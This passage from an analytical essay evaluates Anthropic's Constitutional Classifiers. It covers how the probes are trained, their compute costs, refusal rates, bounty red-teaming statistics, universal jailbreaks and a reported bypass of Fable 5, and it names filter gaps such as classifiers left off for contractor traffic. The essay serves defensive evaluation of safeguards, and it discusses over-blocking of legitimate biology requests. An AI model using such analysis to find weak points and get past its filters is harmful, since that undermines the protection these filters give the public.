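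A single token with an unusually high score could make such a probe stop a harmless reply. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logits over the last $M = 16$ tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left(W^{\top}\psi_{t-k} + b\right)$$

Suppose that fifteen tokens each have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 20. That one token alone would give a probability of harm close to 100%, but the average logit is −2.5, which corresponds to about 8%. A harmful passage should keep the logits high for many tokens, so averaging does not hide it. In use, the filter keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, which requires storing only one number.

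Training has another difficulty, because each example has one label for the whole exchange. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same innocent sentences. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout that beginning. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token by

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{s}\exp(\bar{z}_s/\tau)}$$

At the chosen setting of $\tau = 1$, a token with an average logit of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with −4. The probe can therefore score the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless with almost no penalty. But a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange gets a high weight, which suits a filter that stops the reply after a single alarm.

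On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, roughly 1.4% of attacks got past the probe, almost as few as got past a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe flagged more harmless scientific questions, however. The two also tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their logits worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe reads everything and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. The score for an escalated exchange is

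$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The 7,000 exchanges came from people attacking other filters, so they could not replace an adaptive test of this one.

### What remains of the cost

The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The third column is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the relative compute by the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the first version.

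| System | Compute relative to first version | Estimated share of the guarded model's cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 23.7% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 36% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 6.6% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.8% | 0.050% |

The estimate assumes that the first version used the same share of the guarded model's compute in both studies, although the studies used different models. The result, 0.8%, is close to Anthropic's figure of roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0. The share would be larger for a guarded model that uses less compute, and it also depends on what users send. In the sample behind the 23.7%, the average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so the classifiers used nearly all their compute to process requests.

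Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the original system for their comparison, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic, which would make the drop about a third. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the cascade. These rates come from different periods and different models' traffic, so small differences between them may mean little.

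The 0.05% refusal rate includes any correct refusals, so the false positive rate can't be much higher. Even so, if only one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, at most 1 in 50 refusals is correct. The mistakes are also concentrated among a small group of users. Sharma and colleagues found that the first version's false alarms were more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

### How much the red-teaming counts can show

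For the second paper, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign.

If such weaknesses turn up independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. A count of 13, for instance, gives a 95% confidence interval of 6.9 to 22.2 for the true average. Dividing these limits by the number of queries gives the intervals below.

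| System | Serious weaknesses | Queries | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The first two intervals overlap almost completely, and a direct comparison is also inconclusive. If the exchange classifier were only as robust as the separate classifiers, it would still do at least this well about 25% of the time. The figure is about 15% for the final system compared with the separate classifiers. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems together, which had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 queries. A result that favourable would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Reading the request and reply together therefore probably helps, but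 the counts are not enough to rank the three newer systems.

Even these calculations are generous, because queries are not independent trials. One person may send thousands of queries while developing a single attack, and a few skilled participants can determine the result. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns, and gave participants sample questions and grading criteria in the later ones. These changes probably made the later campaigns more demanding tests, so a fairer comparison would favour the newer systems.

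For a determined attacker, the hours an attack takes may matter more than the number of queries. The one serious weakness in the final system took 30 hours to find, out of an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. No attack got answers to all eight questions at half the detail. But even with no such success in 1,736 hours, the true rate could still be as high as about one success every 580 hours (at 95% confidence), and a well-funded group could afford 580 hours of work.

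The people in a bounty programme may also be less capable than the attackers who matter most. No participant in the cascade's bounty campaign found a universal jailbreak that gave answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Expert red-teamers outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported what it believes was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers.

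An attack that gets past a filter can also make the model's answers less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested how two attacks on the first version of the classifiers affected Claude Opus 4's answers to difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. This does not reassure them much, because the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

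### False refusals after a new model's release

The 0.05% figure came from traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In June 2026, Anthropic released a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, with much stricter filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch because its tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. The alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

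A blocked request went to a less capable Claude model, which could still answer it. This makes a false positive less harmful than an outright refusal, but Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that users still complained of sessions stopping mid-task and that the over-blocking became a running joke.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. If it still catches the dangerous requests that the old one caught, most of the biology requests the old one diverted were ones Anthropic considers safe to answer.

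Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Someone developing a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen it protects against, so a legitimate request and a dangerous one may be worded identically, and a better text classifier can't tell them apart. Anthropic therefore checks the person as well as the text, and gives approved researchers access with looser filters.

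Fable 5 also has classifiers for cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own evaluation, they redirected enough requests that Fable 5 scored similarly on cybersecurity tests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model because of a reported bypass. Anthropic suspended both models for all users, but argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and that other public models had the same abilities. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

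By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new classifier also flagged more of the harmless requests made during routine coding. It also describes a "safety margin" of requests that the filter blocks even though they are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the threshold reaches only those requests. This margin amounts to a low threshold, which produces false positives for legitimate users.

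Anthropic thinks full robustness is probably impossible, so it has proposed grading jailbreaks by severity. The grade would depend on how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. This would be more informative than counting weaknesses, which gives equal weight to a narrow bypass whose results are widely available and one that helps an expert.

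In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had widened the cybersecurity margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable. The filters still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

### Traffic that the filter misses

A system can fail even when its classifier is accurate. One report in the first bounty programme seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let participants see some text after the classifier had flagged it. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that developers need to test the whole system.

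A filter also protects only the traffic that passes through it. Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that its biology classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). A red-teaming campaign against the public service could not have revealed this gap.

### Advantages that other operators lack

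The filter originally covered a narrow subject, detailed help with weapons. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask for this, so Anthropic can block the subject broadly without affecting most users, whereas an email provider can't block every message about invoices. Evidence from other models also suggests that narrow subjects are easier to guard. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute broke the safeguards of every leading model it tested, taking about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Much of this advantage disappears when the filter has to cover most of biology, as Fable 5 shows.

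Anthropic can also spend a great deal on the filter. It has offered rewards of up to $35,000 for a jailbreak, and it already runs a large language model for every request, so a classifier that adds 1% to that cost is a small expense. An email provider would have no such model running already, so the same classifier could become one of its main computing costs.

The third advantage is that Anthropic controls the model it guards. This lets it use a probe, which needs the model's activations. A spam filter has no activations to read because the spammer writes the message elsewhere. Anthropic can also stop a reply or switch to a weaker model, and it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks. A developer who releases a model for download gives up this control, since users can run the model without the filter. Davies reports that downloadable models were 15 times easier to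 compromise than closed ones.
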